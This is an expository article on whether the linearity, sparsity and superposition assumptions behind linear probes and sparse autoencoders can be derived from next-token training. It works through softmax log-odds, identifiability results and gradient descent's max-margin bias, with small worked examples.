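# Do the linearity, sparsity and superposition assumptions of interpretability follow from how networks are trained?

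## What interpretability assumes, and what a derivation would have to show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Two of its standard tools are the linear probe, which tests whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers reveals a given property of the input, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks those numbers up into recurring components that nobody has named in advance. Researchers who use these tools assume some or all of three things: that a network represents properties of its input as directions in a space (linearity), that only a few of these properties are active at any one time (sparsity), and that the network stores more of them than the space has dimensions (superposition). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts linearity and superposition among the field's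 core hypotheses and notes that nobody has rigorously proven them. The three assumptions may follow from how networks are trained, or they may just be convenient, since a network that satisfied them would be much easier to analyse.

### Activations and training

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's d outputs for a given input, called its activations, form a point h in a d-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across all d numbers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information from the first layer to the last. The residual stream is therefore, by construction,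 a sum of contributions from the model's components. Interpretability researchers hypothesize that it is also a sum of contributions from features, which are properties of the input that the network represents.

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). At its last layer, the model represents the preceding text as a vector, the context embedding. It has another vector, the unembedding, for each possible token, and takes the inner product of the context embedding with each of these. The softmax function exponentiates the inner products and rescales them into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly changing all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it fastest. The loss has no term for features,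 directions or sparsity, so if networks have these properties, the explanation must be less direct.

### How the two tools work

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects activations h for inputs with known labels, such as sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that σ(w · h + b) is close to the label. Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The network stays frozen. Good accuracy on new inputs means that the property is linearly decodable at that layer, but this result needs some care because a probe with d weights and an offset can fit any yes-or-no labelling of d + 1 points in general position, whatever the network has learned. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the usual safeguard, a control task that measures how much of a probe's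 accuracy comes from its own capacity. A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the property is absent, because a nonlinear probe may still find it.

An SAE needs no labels. It is a network with one wide hidden layer, and it learns to reproduce activations from a small number of active hidden units. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, unit i computes

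fᵢ(h) = ReLU(uᵢ · h + bᵢ),

and the SAE reconstructs the activation as

ĥ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) vᵢ.

The vectors vᵢ form the dictionary, and researchers read each of them as the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average over many activations of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖vᵢ‖.

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty with strength λ that pushes most units to zero. It is used instead of a count of active units, which gradient descent can't minimize because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Without the factor ‖vᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every vᵢ to compensate, without reducing the number of active units.

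Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million units on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained variance could come from features that the dictionary lacks or from structure that no sum of a few directions would capture, and the loss alone is not enough to determine which.

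### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows where interpretability relies on these assumptions. A layer with two dimensions represents three features, whose values x₁, x₂, x₃ are each 0 or 1. The features' directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2). The activation is h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃, and the inner product of any two different directions is −½.

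If only feature 1 is on, then h = w₁, and its inner products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative numbers are interference, the effect of an active feature on the readout of others whose directions aren't orthogonal to its own. A ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). With features 1 and 2 both on, the inner products are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right features at half their true strength. With all three on, the directions cancel and h is zero, the same as when all three are off.

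A linear probe for feature 1 can use the direction w₁ and a threshold of ¼, so its formula relies on linearity. The probe is right for seven of the eight possible combinations of features. It fails when all three are on, where no decoder could succeed. Sparsity helps the probe indirectly by making that combination rare.

The SAE builds in all three assumptions. It writes h as a weighted sum of fixed vectors (linearity), it has three units for two dimensions (superposition), and it needs the penalty (sparsity) because reconstruction alone doesn't determine the code. For example, the point h = w₁ also equals (1 + c)w₁ + cw₂ + cw₃ for every positive c, so all of these codes reconstruct it perfectly. Their total activity is 1 + 3c, so the penalty is smallest at c = 0.

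That choice is right only if the features are sparse. When all three are on, h = 0, so an SAE with dictionary vectors w₁, w₂, w₃ and no offsets outputs zero. It reconstructs h without error and incurs no penalty, but it is wrong about every feature. If features 1 and 2 always came on together, a single unit pointing along w₁ + w₂, which also has length 1, would incur half the penalty of two separate units. A low loss therefore shows that a sparse description of the activations exists, but not that the network computes with the same components.

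### Linearity, sparsity and superposition as separate claims

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave the definitions that most later work uses. A representation is linear if each feature i has a direction wᵢ and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The features can be complicated functions of the input, since only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on what we count as its features.

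Linearity in this sense concerns how a network encodes a feature in its activations, and it is a stronger condition than a probe needs. Suppose a network encodes x as h = (x, x²). A linear probe can recover x perfectly from the first coordinate. But raising x from 0 to 1 moves h by (1, 1), and raising it from 1 to 2 moves h by (1, 3), so there is no single direction in which h moves as x increases (no "concept direction"). A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence of linearity than a user of SAEs or of steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour) would want.

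Sparsity means that most feature values are zero on most inputs. Barez and colleagues also stress that the activations need not contain many zeros. In the example above, turning on feature 2 alone makes both coordinates of h nonzero. Sparse weights and sparse neuron activations are separate properties, and a proof about either does not establish that feature values are sparse.

Superposition means that a linear representation holds more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues put the feature directions wᵢ in the columns of a matrix W and say there is superposition if WᵀW, the table of inner products between directions, has no inverse. The columns must belong to features the network represents, since a column of zeros would also make WᵀW singular. In the example, WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else. Each row adds up to zero, so the matrix sends (1, 1, 1) to zero,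 which is why "all on" and "all off" have the same representation. Directions can overlap without superposition. Two directions at 60 degrees in a plane interfere with each other, but WᵀW is invertible and two linear readouts can recover both values exactly.

Linearity, sparsity and superposition can mostly occur without one another. If two features lie on the two axes of a plane and both vary on every input, the code is linear but has neither sparsity nor superposition. If the same two features are rare, the code is also sparse, but still has no superposition. Three always-active features whose directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart give superposition without sparsity, although only the differences between their values can be recovered. A rare feature whose value sets an angle on a circle is sparse but not linear. Superposition requires linearity only by definition, because Elhage and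 colleagues reserve the word for linear codes. A network could also store more features than it has dimensions in a nonlinear code, for example by using the successive decimal digits of one number.

Superposition is plausible when features are sparse, because sparse features seldom occur together. Interference between them then does little harm, and a network may gain more from storing extra features than it loses. This does not make superposition inevitable, nor does it explain why features are sparse. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the experimenters chose the probability that each feature is zero.

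Users of SAEs often also assume that each direction has a meaning a person can grasp in isolation. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, calls this monosemanticity and distinguishes it from linearity. A network might devote a direction to something like a loop counter, which has a clear role in a computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A derivation of linearity would therefore not establish monosemanticity.

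### How much has to be linear

The linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions, has no fixed scope. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separates a weak form, on which "some or many" of the features a network uses have their own directions, from a strong form that covers "all (or the vast majority)". Lee and colleagues shorten these to "some" and "all". Dropping "the vast majority" matters because a single circular feature refutes a claim about all features but is only weak evidence against a claim about most of them.

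Smith thinks SAEs can be useful if the weak form and superposition hold, but that a plan to list every feature of a model and check each for danger needs the strong form. In 2024 he considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Reviewing his post later, he wrote that he should have been more confident and that the strong form is wrong.

Use of the term has grown much faster than agreement on it. Lee and colleagues used Google Scholar results to count 612 papers that explicitly used it by December 2025, up from 5 by the end of 2022. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. The weak form is also very hard to refute, because it claims only that some features have directions, and a defender can always reply that a feature without one was not among them.

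Lee and colleagues therefore propose to state the hypothesis about one case at a time. Each statement specifies a model M, a location l inside it, a feature f, a distribution D of inputs, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The model forms a linear representation of f at l if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that the prediction Wh + b, where h is the activation at l, has an average error of at most ε over D. The model uses that representation if a specified intervention on h changes its output in the way that a change in f should, so a probe alone can establish that the representation forms but not that the model uses it.

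Their survey illustrates why each item must be specified. In a transformer trained on records of Othello games, linear probes for "white" and "black" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% at the fourth layer. Only the choice of feature differed. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the problems in one word-analogy test and under 30% in a larger one. The proposal is limited because its formation clause requires only a good readout, so the code (x, x²) passes. It also does not cover sparsity and superposition, which concern many features at once.

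### Where an assumption could come from

An assumption about representations could follow from the data, the optimum of the objective, the particular optimum that gradient descent selects, or the architecture.

Sparsity could come from the data. Most texts are not about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, regardless of which network processes them. But how often things occur in the world does not determine which features a network forms. Every token has a position in its text, so a network may well rely on some features that are never absent.

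To derive a property from the training objective, one has to show that every solution with the lowest loss has that property. A quick test is to look for changes that remove the property without changing the loss. For example, multiplying all context embeddings by an invertible matrix A and all unembeddings by the inverse of Aᵀ preserves every inner product, and therefore every probability. Straight lines remain straight, but lengths and angles can become almost anything. The cross-entropy loss therefore cannot by itself explain why two concept directions in the last layer should be perpendicular. In the middle of a network, even a nonlinear distortion of the activations leaves the loss unchanged if the later layers are flexible enough to undo it.

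When many solutions fit equally well, a training algorithm's tendency to reach particular ones is called its implicit bias. For example, suppose the loss is (a + b − 2)² and both weights start at zero. The gradient is always the same for a and b, so gradient descent keeps them equal and stops at (1, 1). It never reaches the sparser solution (2, 0), which fits just as well. A different starting point can lead to a different solution, so results about implicit bias depend on where training starts.

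The architecture restricts what later layers can do with a representation. Elhage and colleagues argue that linear codes are efficient for networks because a neuron computes a weighted sum and can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, whereas a nonlinear code would take several layers to unpack. They acknowledge that nonlinear codes are possible, and their claim that such codes are generally inefficient is an intuition.

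### What counts as a derivation

A derivation supports the use of a probe or an SAE only if someone can check its premises in a real model. Many proofs start from a list of true features with known statistics. No such list exists for natural data, so Elhage and colleagues had to invent one. A premise about how often two words occur together is easier to check, because anyone with the training corpus can count the co-occurrences.

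The derivation's conclusion must also hold at the layer where researchers apply the tool. Lee and colleagues point out that the main theoretical results on language models cover only the last layer, just before the softmax, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one study of features such as truthfulness and refusal in a 28-layer model, probes and steering worked best at the 15th layer. Templeton and colleagues likewise trained their SAEs on the middle layer. A theorem about the last layer doesn't directly support such work unless a further argument extends the result to earlier layers.

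Finally, a derivation should predict something that could turn out false and that rival explanations do not also predict. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are a poor test of superposition, because they can appear even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, according to work cited by Barez and colleagues. Interpretable SAE features are also a poor test, because dictionary learning can find them without superposition. A better prediction would specify the condition under which a direction should disappear. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues tested such a condition in 2025 and found that linear structure tends to appear for relations whose terms often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, and to be missing for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive.

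## What predicting the next token through a softmax implies about concept directions

The output layer offers the shortest route from training to linear structure, because a softmax ties ratios of probabilities to differences between vectors. Write f(x) for the context embedding of a text x, and g(y) for the unembedding of a token y. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x),

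where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all tokens y′. Z(x) cancels when we divide the probabilities of two tokens, and taking logarithms gives

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two tokens. The difference between their unembeddings is therefore a linear probe that recovers these log-odds exactly from the context embedding. This holds for any weights, trained or untrained. Training affects whether this difference is the same across pairs of tokens.

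### Equal odds and parallel differences

Suppose a model's vectors have two dimensions, and the contexts "The hero of the story is a" and "The portrait shows a" have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). After the hero context, the model makes "king" four times as likely as "queen" and "man" four times as likely as "woman". After the portrait context, both pairs are even. If g(king) − g(queen) = (a, b), the two contexts give

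a + b = log 4 and a − b = log 1 = 0,

so a = b = log 2. The difference g(man) − g(woman) satisfies the same two equations, so it is the same vector, roughly (0.69, 0.69). The four unembeddings form a parallelogram, and g(king) − g(queen) + g(woman) lands exactly on g(man).

With the hero context alone, the only constraint would be a + b = log 4. King minus queen could then be (log 4, 0) and man minus woman (0, log 4), which are perpendicular. In d dimensions, equal log-odds guarantee equal differences only if the log-odds match in d contexts with linearly independent embeddings. If the embeddings span a smaller subspace, only the projections of the differences onto that subspace must agree.

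*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a version that holds in both directions. Two differences are parallel, within the subspace that affects predictions, if and only if the log-odds of one pair are a fixed nonzero multiple of the log-odds of the other in every context. If the multiple were two, the model would give odds of 16 to 1 for man over woman whenever it gave odds of 4 to 1 for king over queen. Parallel differences are thus a geometric expression of a regularity in the model's predictions. The proof doesn't depend on what the strings mean, so the differences between meaningless strings could be parallel too.

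Whether real text has this regularity is an empirical question. The context "In chess, the most powerful piece is" makes "the queen" much more likely than "the king" but has no comparable effect on "woman" and "man". In contexts like this one, the difference between "queen" and "king" does not match the difference between "woman" and "man".

### The latent concept model

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to derive the regularity from a simplified model of text with m binary concepts, such as gender and royalty. Each combination of concept values has its own token, so the token determines the value of every concept (the map from concepts to tokens is injective). With just these two concepts, the tokens could be "king", "queen", "man" and "woman".

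A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. The next token keeps the fixed values, and the open ones follow their distribution given the fixed ones. With m binary concepts, there are 2ᵐ tokens and 3ᵐ possible contexts, since a context can fix each concept at either value or leave it open.

Their Theorem 3 concerns one concept at a time, such as gender. Let α = log [P(male) / P(female)] be the overall log-odds of gender. Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the model gives log-odds α to every pair of tokens that differ only in gender. Let S be the space spanned by the embeddings of those contexts. Then the unembedding differences for gender are parallel once we project them onto S.

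To prove the theorem, let δ and δ′ be two such differences, for example king minus queen and man minus woman. By the log-odds identity, the premise means that f(x) · δ = α and f(x) · δ′ = α for every context x that leaves gender open. Subtracting gives f(x) · (δ − δ′) = 0 for all of these contexts, so δ − δ′ is perpendicular to S. Therefore δ and δ′ have the same projection onto S, which is slightly more than the theorem claims.

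### What the theorem leaves out

If male and female are equally likely, α is zero. Every difference is then perpendicular to every context that leaves gender open, so its projection onto S is the zero vector. The theorem still holds, because the zero vector counts as parallel to every vector, but it no longer provides a direction. Even when α isn't zero, the projected difference has the same inner product, α, with every context the theorem covers, so it reflects the concept's base rate. The theorem doesn't cover the contexts that a gender probe has to separate, which are those that fix gender as male and those that fix it as female.

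The premise is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Jiang and colleagues argue that it holds if the concepts are independent, since the true odds of male to female are then the same whatever else a context fixes. But a context that fixes the person as royal gives "man" and "woman" a true probability of zero, so their true odds are 0/0, which is undefined. The premise still requires the model to give them log-odds α. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the model will have some odds for the pair, but the data don't determine them. In the example with two concepts, three contexts leave gender open, and only the one that also leaves royalty open allows both pairs. The data therefore supply only one equation, as the hero context did on its own.

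In natural language, "man" can follow "The ruler of a kingdom is a", so the odds of "man" to "woman" there have a true value. But independence between idealized concepts no longer guarantees that these odds match those of "king" to "queen", so someone would have to check this in the text.

Jiang and colleagues also treat concepts that depend on each other. They connect the concepts in a graph, so that each is independent of the rest once its neighbours are known. Their Theorem 10 shows that the projected differences for a concept with k neighbours lie in a subspace of at most 2ᵏ dimensions, or 1,024 for ten neighbours. The premise implies more than this, because it makes the odds in each context the same for all pairs of tokens that differ only in the concept. The subtraction above then shows again that the projections are equal. The result is strong because the premise again covers tokens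 that the context rules out. For example, if women are rarer among royals than among commoners, the model must give "king" and "queen" the commoners' odds in a context about a commoner, where neither word can occur.

A small example shows that good predictions don't guarantee parallel differences. Let gender and royalty be independent, with both values of each equally likely, and let a model have these unembeddings in three dimensions:

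| Token | Unembedding |
|---|---|
| king | (1, 1, 0) |
| queen | (−1, 1, 0) |
| man | (0, −1, 1) |
| woman | (0, −1, −1) |

Suppose each context has the embedding (sG, sR, sG), where s is a large number. G is 1 for male, −1 for female and 0 if the context leaves gender open, and R is defined the same way for royal and common. The score of "king" is then s(G + R), the score of "queen" is s(−G + R), and so on. If the context leaves both concepts open, all four tokens get probability ¼. If it is royal but leaves gender open, "king" and "queen" get almost ½ each. As s grows, all the predictions approach the true probabilities.

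In every context, the log-odds of king over queen and of man over woman are both 2sG. Yet the vectors king minus queen, (2, 0, 0), and man minus woman, (0, 0, 2), are perpendicular. This is possible because the first and third coordinates of every context embedding are equal, so the context embeddings span only a plane. Projected onto that plane, both differences become (1, 0, 1).

Jiang and colleagues call the requirement that log-odds match under every possible condition "stringent" for language, so they use gradient descent to explain why the differences are parallel in the whole space.

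### What a model's predictions determine

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that, under a mild condition, the representations of a large family of models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, are identifiable up to a linear map. A quantity is identifiable if the predictions determine it uniquely. The result means that applying an invertible matrix A to the context embeddings and undoing it in the unembeddings is almost the only way to change the representations without changing the predictions.

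Their proof also starts from log-odds. Let (f, g) and (f̃, g̃) be two models with d dimensions and identical predictions. For every context x and every pair of tokens,

f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) = f̃(x) · (g̃(y₁) − g̃(y₂)).

Suppose we pick d pairs of tokens whose unembedding differences are linearly independent in both models, and make these differences the columns of two matrices, L and L̃. The d equations are then Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x). Both matrices are invertible, so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀf̃(x), and one model's embeddings are a fixed linear map of the other's. This requires at least d + 1 tokens, and language models usually have many more. Swapping the roles of contexts and tokens shows that the unembeddings are also related by a fixed linear map, up to a constant vector added to all of them, but this requires d contexts with linearly independent embeddings. The model in the table has no such set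 of contexts, which is why its gender differences can point in different directions.

Marconato and colleagues drop this requirement and also allow the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. In their version, a linear map relates only the parts of the vectors that contribute to the inner products. The other parts can differ in any way. Differences that are parallel in one model are therefore guaranteed to be parallel in the other only within the subspace that affects predictions.

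They apply the same reasoning to linear probes. Let s be a text and q a question about it, such as "Is the text written in English?" Suppose that the embedding of the text followed by the question depends on the embedding of the text alone through f(sq) = Bf(s) + c, where the matrix B and the vector c are the same for every text. The log-odds of "yes" over "no" after the question are then

f(sq) · (g(yes) − g(no)) = f(s) · w + b,

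with w = Bᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)) and b = c · (g(yes) − g(no)). A linear probe on the text alone can therefore predict how the model will answer. If another model's embeddings are f̃(x) = Mf(x), with M invertible, then f̃(sq) = MBM⁻¹f̃(s) + Mc, so the property holds there as well. Hence the paper's title: under suitable conditions, either all the models with the same predictions have the property or none of them do.

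The theorem explains why separately trained models might share linear structure, but not why they have any. It allows for the possibility that none of them do, and ruling that out would require a premise about the text. It also assumes that the models make identical predictions. Marconato and colleagues note that two models trained on the same text would do so if both matched its distribution exactly, but a softmax can't match it exactly if some continuations never occur, because it can't give them zero probability.

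Real models also seem to be more regular than the theorem requires. Researchers often plot embeddings and unembeddings along the few directions in which they vary most, and these plots show parallel differences. If the parts of the vectors that don't affect predictions were large, they would dominate the plots and hide the parallels. Marconato and colleagues suggest that these parts may be small because the chosen number of dimensions happens to leave none, or because the architecture or training algorithm tends to produce models without them.

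### Probe directions, steering directions and the causal inner product

The choice of A also affects whether the same direction can be used both to probe for a concept and to steer with it. Suppose that king minus queen is (1, 0) and king minus man is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to a context's embedding makes the context more male, because it raises the log-odds of king over queen by 1. But it also makes the context more royal, because it raises the log-odds of king over man by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of king over queen by the same amount and leaves those of king over man unchanged. The best probe for gender and the best steering vector for gender are therefore 45 degrees apart. In an equivalent model where king minus queen is still (1, 0) but king minus man is (0, 1), the vector (1, 0) works for both.

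*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the difference between steering vectors and probes in general terms. When an invertible matrix A transforms the embeddings, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. The paper proves that no rule for turning probes into steering vectors is consistent with every invertible A, except the trivial rule that turns every probe into zero. A researcher who wants to use one vector for both purposes has to choose an inner product, and the loss doesn't determine which one.

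*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a "causal inner product", defined as one that makes two concepts perpendicular whenever they are causally separable, meaning that either can change without the other. For example, gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. If there are enough separable concepts, this inner product turns the unembedding difference for a concept into its steering vector, just as (1, 0) served as both in the equivalent model above.

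Their practical version defines the inner product of u and v as uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. This amounts to whitening, which subtracts the mean from the unembeddings and rescales them to have equal variance in every direction. Whitening leaves every prediction the same if the context embeddings are changed to match, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

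One advantage of this choice is that the angles don't depend on which of the equivalent models training produced. If we multiply all unembeddings by an invertible matrix B, then Σ becomes BΣBᵀ, and the inner product of any two differences between unembeddings stays the same. A covariance matrix that weights tokens by their frequency would also give stable angles, but different ones. The case for Park and colleagues' version therefore depends on whether it makes separable concepts, and only those, perpendicular.

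Park and colleagues found directions in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, for concepts including gender, translation and country–capital pairs, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. According to Lee and colleagues, the directions of separable concepts were close to perpendicular. The method can only test concepts that pairs of single tokens express. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), Nguyen and Leng regard this as a serious limit for complex or context-dependent concepts, and instead estimate directions from differences between activations.

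Golechha and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening makes almost all vectors nearly perpendicular. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever it had learned. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are still nearly perpendicular. The inner product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096.

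They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, using the code from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025). That follow-up paper extends the method to categories such as "animal" and "mammal". The near-perpendicular pattern also appeared for made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and for a random, untrained unembedding matrix. Words for joy were scattered around zero on the sadness axis, where one would expect opposites to have negative values.

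The objection is convincing about right angles. If random vectors and nonsense categories produce the same angles, the angles can't show that a model has learned which concepts are separable. The result for joy and sadness is more damaging to the causal inner product, because these concepts don't vary independently and their directions still look perpendicular. But the objection doesn't apply to parallel differences. Two unrelated difference vectors in thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to point the same way by chance, so a gender direction shared by many pairs of words still needs an explanation.

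## How gradient descent aligns concept directions in the output layer

In the latent concept model, a context that fixes gender as male gives "queen" and "woman" a probability of exactly zero. A softmax can only approach zero, so the loss on such a context keeps falling as the vectors grow and never reaches its minimum. Jiang and colleagues use a classical result about linear classifiers to argue that this endless growth makes the unembedding differences for a concept parallel in the whole space, including the part that the log-odds leave undetermined.

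### The maximum-margin direction

Suppose a linear classifier with weight vector w has to make w · xₙ positive for every data point xₙ (a point with a negative label enters with its sign flipped). Its loss is the sum of exp(−w · xₙ). If some w gets every point right, the data are linearly separable, and lengthening that w always lowers the loss, so no finite w is best. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after t steps of gradient descent

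w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ · xₙ ≥ 1 for all n. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction, meaning that its smallest inner product with any data point is as large as a unit vector can make it. The starting point affects only the remainder, so its influence on the direction of w fades.

This happens because each gradient descent step moves w along a sum of the data points weighted by exp(−w · xₙ). As w grows, the points with the smallest w · xₙ, which are the hardest to classify, dominate this sum. w therefore ends up as a positive combination of these points, which is the condition that defines ŵ. The logistic loss gives the same result because it has the same exponential tail.

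The direction converges very slowly. After t steps, the loss shrinks like 1/t but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving the error reached after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. The result also depends on the algorithm. Soudry and colleagues note that the bias changes under Adam, an optimizer with adaptive step sizes that is common in language-model training. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to deep networks whose output scales with a power of their weights.

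### A classification problem inside next-token prediction

Take one context that fixes gender as male and leaves everything else open, with embedding f₁, and another that fixes it as female, with embedding f₀. Let Δ be the unembedding of a male word minus that of its female counterpart. By the log-odds identity, the male context makes the female word exp(−Δ · f₁) times as likely as the male one, and the female context makes the male word exp(Δ · f₀) times as likely as the female one. Both ratios should be zero, so Jiang and colleagues study the loss

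Σ [exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)],

with one term for each pair of words. Each Δ faces the same classification problem, whose data points are f₁ and −f₀. Their Theorem 4 follows at once: if the context embeddings stay fixed and gradient descent trains the unembeddings, all the differences converge to the same direction.

For example, let f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (0, −1). The loss for Δ = (a, b) is then e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ. If the steps are small and t is their number times their size, the solution is

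a(t) = log(eᵃ⁽⁰⁾ + t) and b(t) = log(eᵇ⁽⁰⁾ + t).

Suppose king minus queen starts at (3, 0) and man minus woman starts at (0, 3), so the two vectors are perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.43 at t = 1, 0.94 at t = 10 and above 0.999 at t = 100. Both end up pointing along (1, 1), the shortest vector whose inner products with (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at least 1.

The theorem as stated requires only that f₁ and f₀ differ, but the proof also needs the data to be separable. If f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (2, 0), no Δ gives the right prediction in both contexts. The first coordinate of Δ converges to a finite value and the second never changes, so the differences need not become parallel. This gap matters little in practice, since a model that already predicts the right gender in both contexts meets the separability condition.

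The starting point matters more. In the earlier example of good predictions without parallel differences, king minus queen was (2, 0, 0) and man minus woman was (0, 0, 2). If the contexts are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), each step of gradient descent adds the same multiple of (1, 0, 1) to both differences. Once these multiples add up to u, the differences are (2 + u, 0, u) and (u, 0, 2 + u). Their cosine reaches 0.99 only when u is about 13, and by then the loss for each pair is about 10⁻¹². If the differences had started with length 0.02, u = 0.13 would have been enough, and the loss would hardly have fallen. The theorem is therefore more informative about networks that start from small weights.

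It also leaves out most of the training problem. The example had two contexts, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, −1). If a third context, with embedding (0.5, 0.2), fixes the person as both royal and male, king minus queen must satisfy a third constraint, and its maximum-margin vector changes from (1, 1) to (1.6, 1). The new context rules out both "man" and "woman", so it puts no such constraint on man minus woman. If man minus woman still converges to the direction (1, 1), the two difference vectors end up 13 degrees apart. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar effect with three concepts, where training on too few kinds of context makes the direction of one concept depend on the value of another.

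### Training the context embeddings as well

In Theorem 5, gradient descent updates the context embeddings too. The simplest case has two vectors, u and v, and the loss L = exp(−u · v). A step of size η adds ηLv to u and ηLu to v. This multiplies the sum u + v by 1 + ηL and the difference u − v by 1 − ηL. The sum keeps its direction and grows without limit while the difference shrinks, so u and v end up pointing the same way, unless they start as exact opposites (u = −v).

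The full theorem assumes that the Δs and the two context embeddings, f₁ and f₀, all start perpendicular to one another. It also assumes that the Δs start with equal lengths, as do f₁ and f₀. Random vectors in many dimensions nearly satisfy these conditions. By symmetry, each training step adds the same multiple of f₁ − f₀ to every Δ, and adds a multiple of the sum of the Δs to f₁ − f₀. The Δs and f₁ − f₀ therefore converge to the same direction.

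Δ is a probe for gender, and f₁ − f₀ is a steering vector, because adding it to the female context's embedding produces the male one. The cross-entropy loss allows any angle below 90 degrees between them, but gradient descent on the simplified loss aligns them, so the same direction works as both a probe and a steering vector.

Matching directions also give a reason for right angles. If gender and royalty are independent, the odds of "king" to "queen" are the same in a context that fixes the person as royal and in one that leaves both concepts open. Subtracting the two log-odds equations gives

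(g(king) − g(queen)) · (f(royal) − f(open)) = 0.

If the context differences for royalty are parallel to its unembedding differences, the unembedding directions for gender and royalty must be perpendicular. But in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, dependent concepts also had nearly perpendicular directions, so independence can't be the only cause of perpendicularity.

### Simulations and tests on LLaMA-2

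To go beyond the simplified loss, Jiang and colleagues trained a model with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They generated random graphs of 3 to 7 binary concepts, with conditional probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and drew combinations of concept values from them. They hid some values at random and trained the model to predict the full combination. The model had as many dimensions as concepts and stored a separate vector for each context and each token. The table gives average cosines between difference vectors for the same concept, where 1 means they are all parallel.

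| Training set-up | Between unembedding differences | Between context differences | Between the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7 concepts, stochastic gradient descent | 0.972–0.997 | 0.971–0.985 | 0.973–0.990 |
| 3–7 concepts, Adam | 0.910–0.996 | 0.918–0.977 | 0.926–0.983 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 patterns of hidden values | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
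| 12 concepts, some combinations missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

These results address several objections to the theorems. The alignment appears with the full loss, in finite time, from ordinary random starting points and with Adam. Reducing the number of dimensions weakened it only slightly. The alignment is less robust when some combinations of concepts have no token, as in any real language, and it weakens most for the context differences. Jiang and colleagues suggest that insufficient training or the extra zero probabilities may be the cause.

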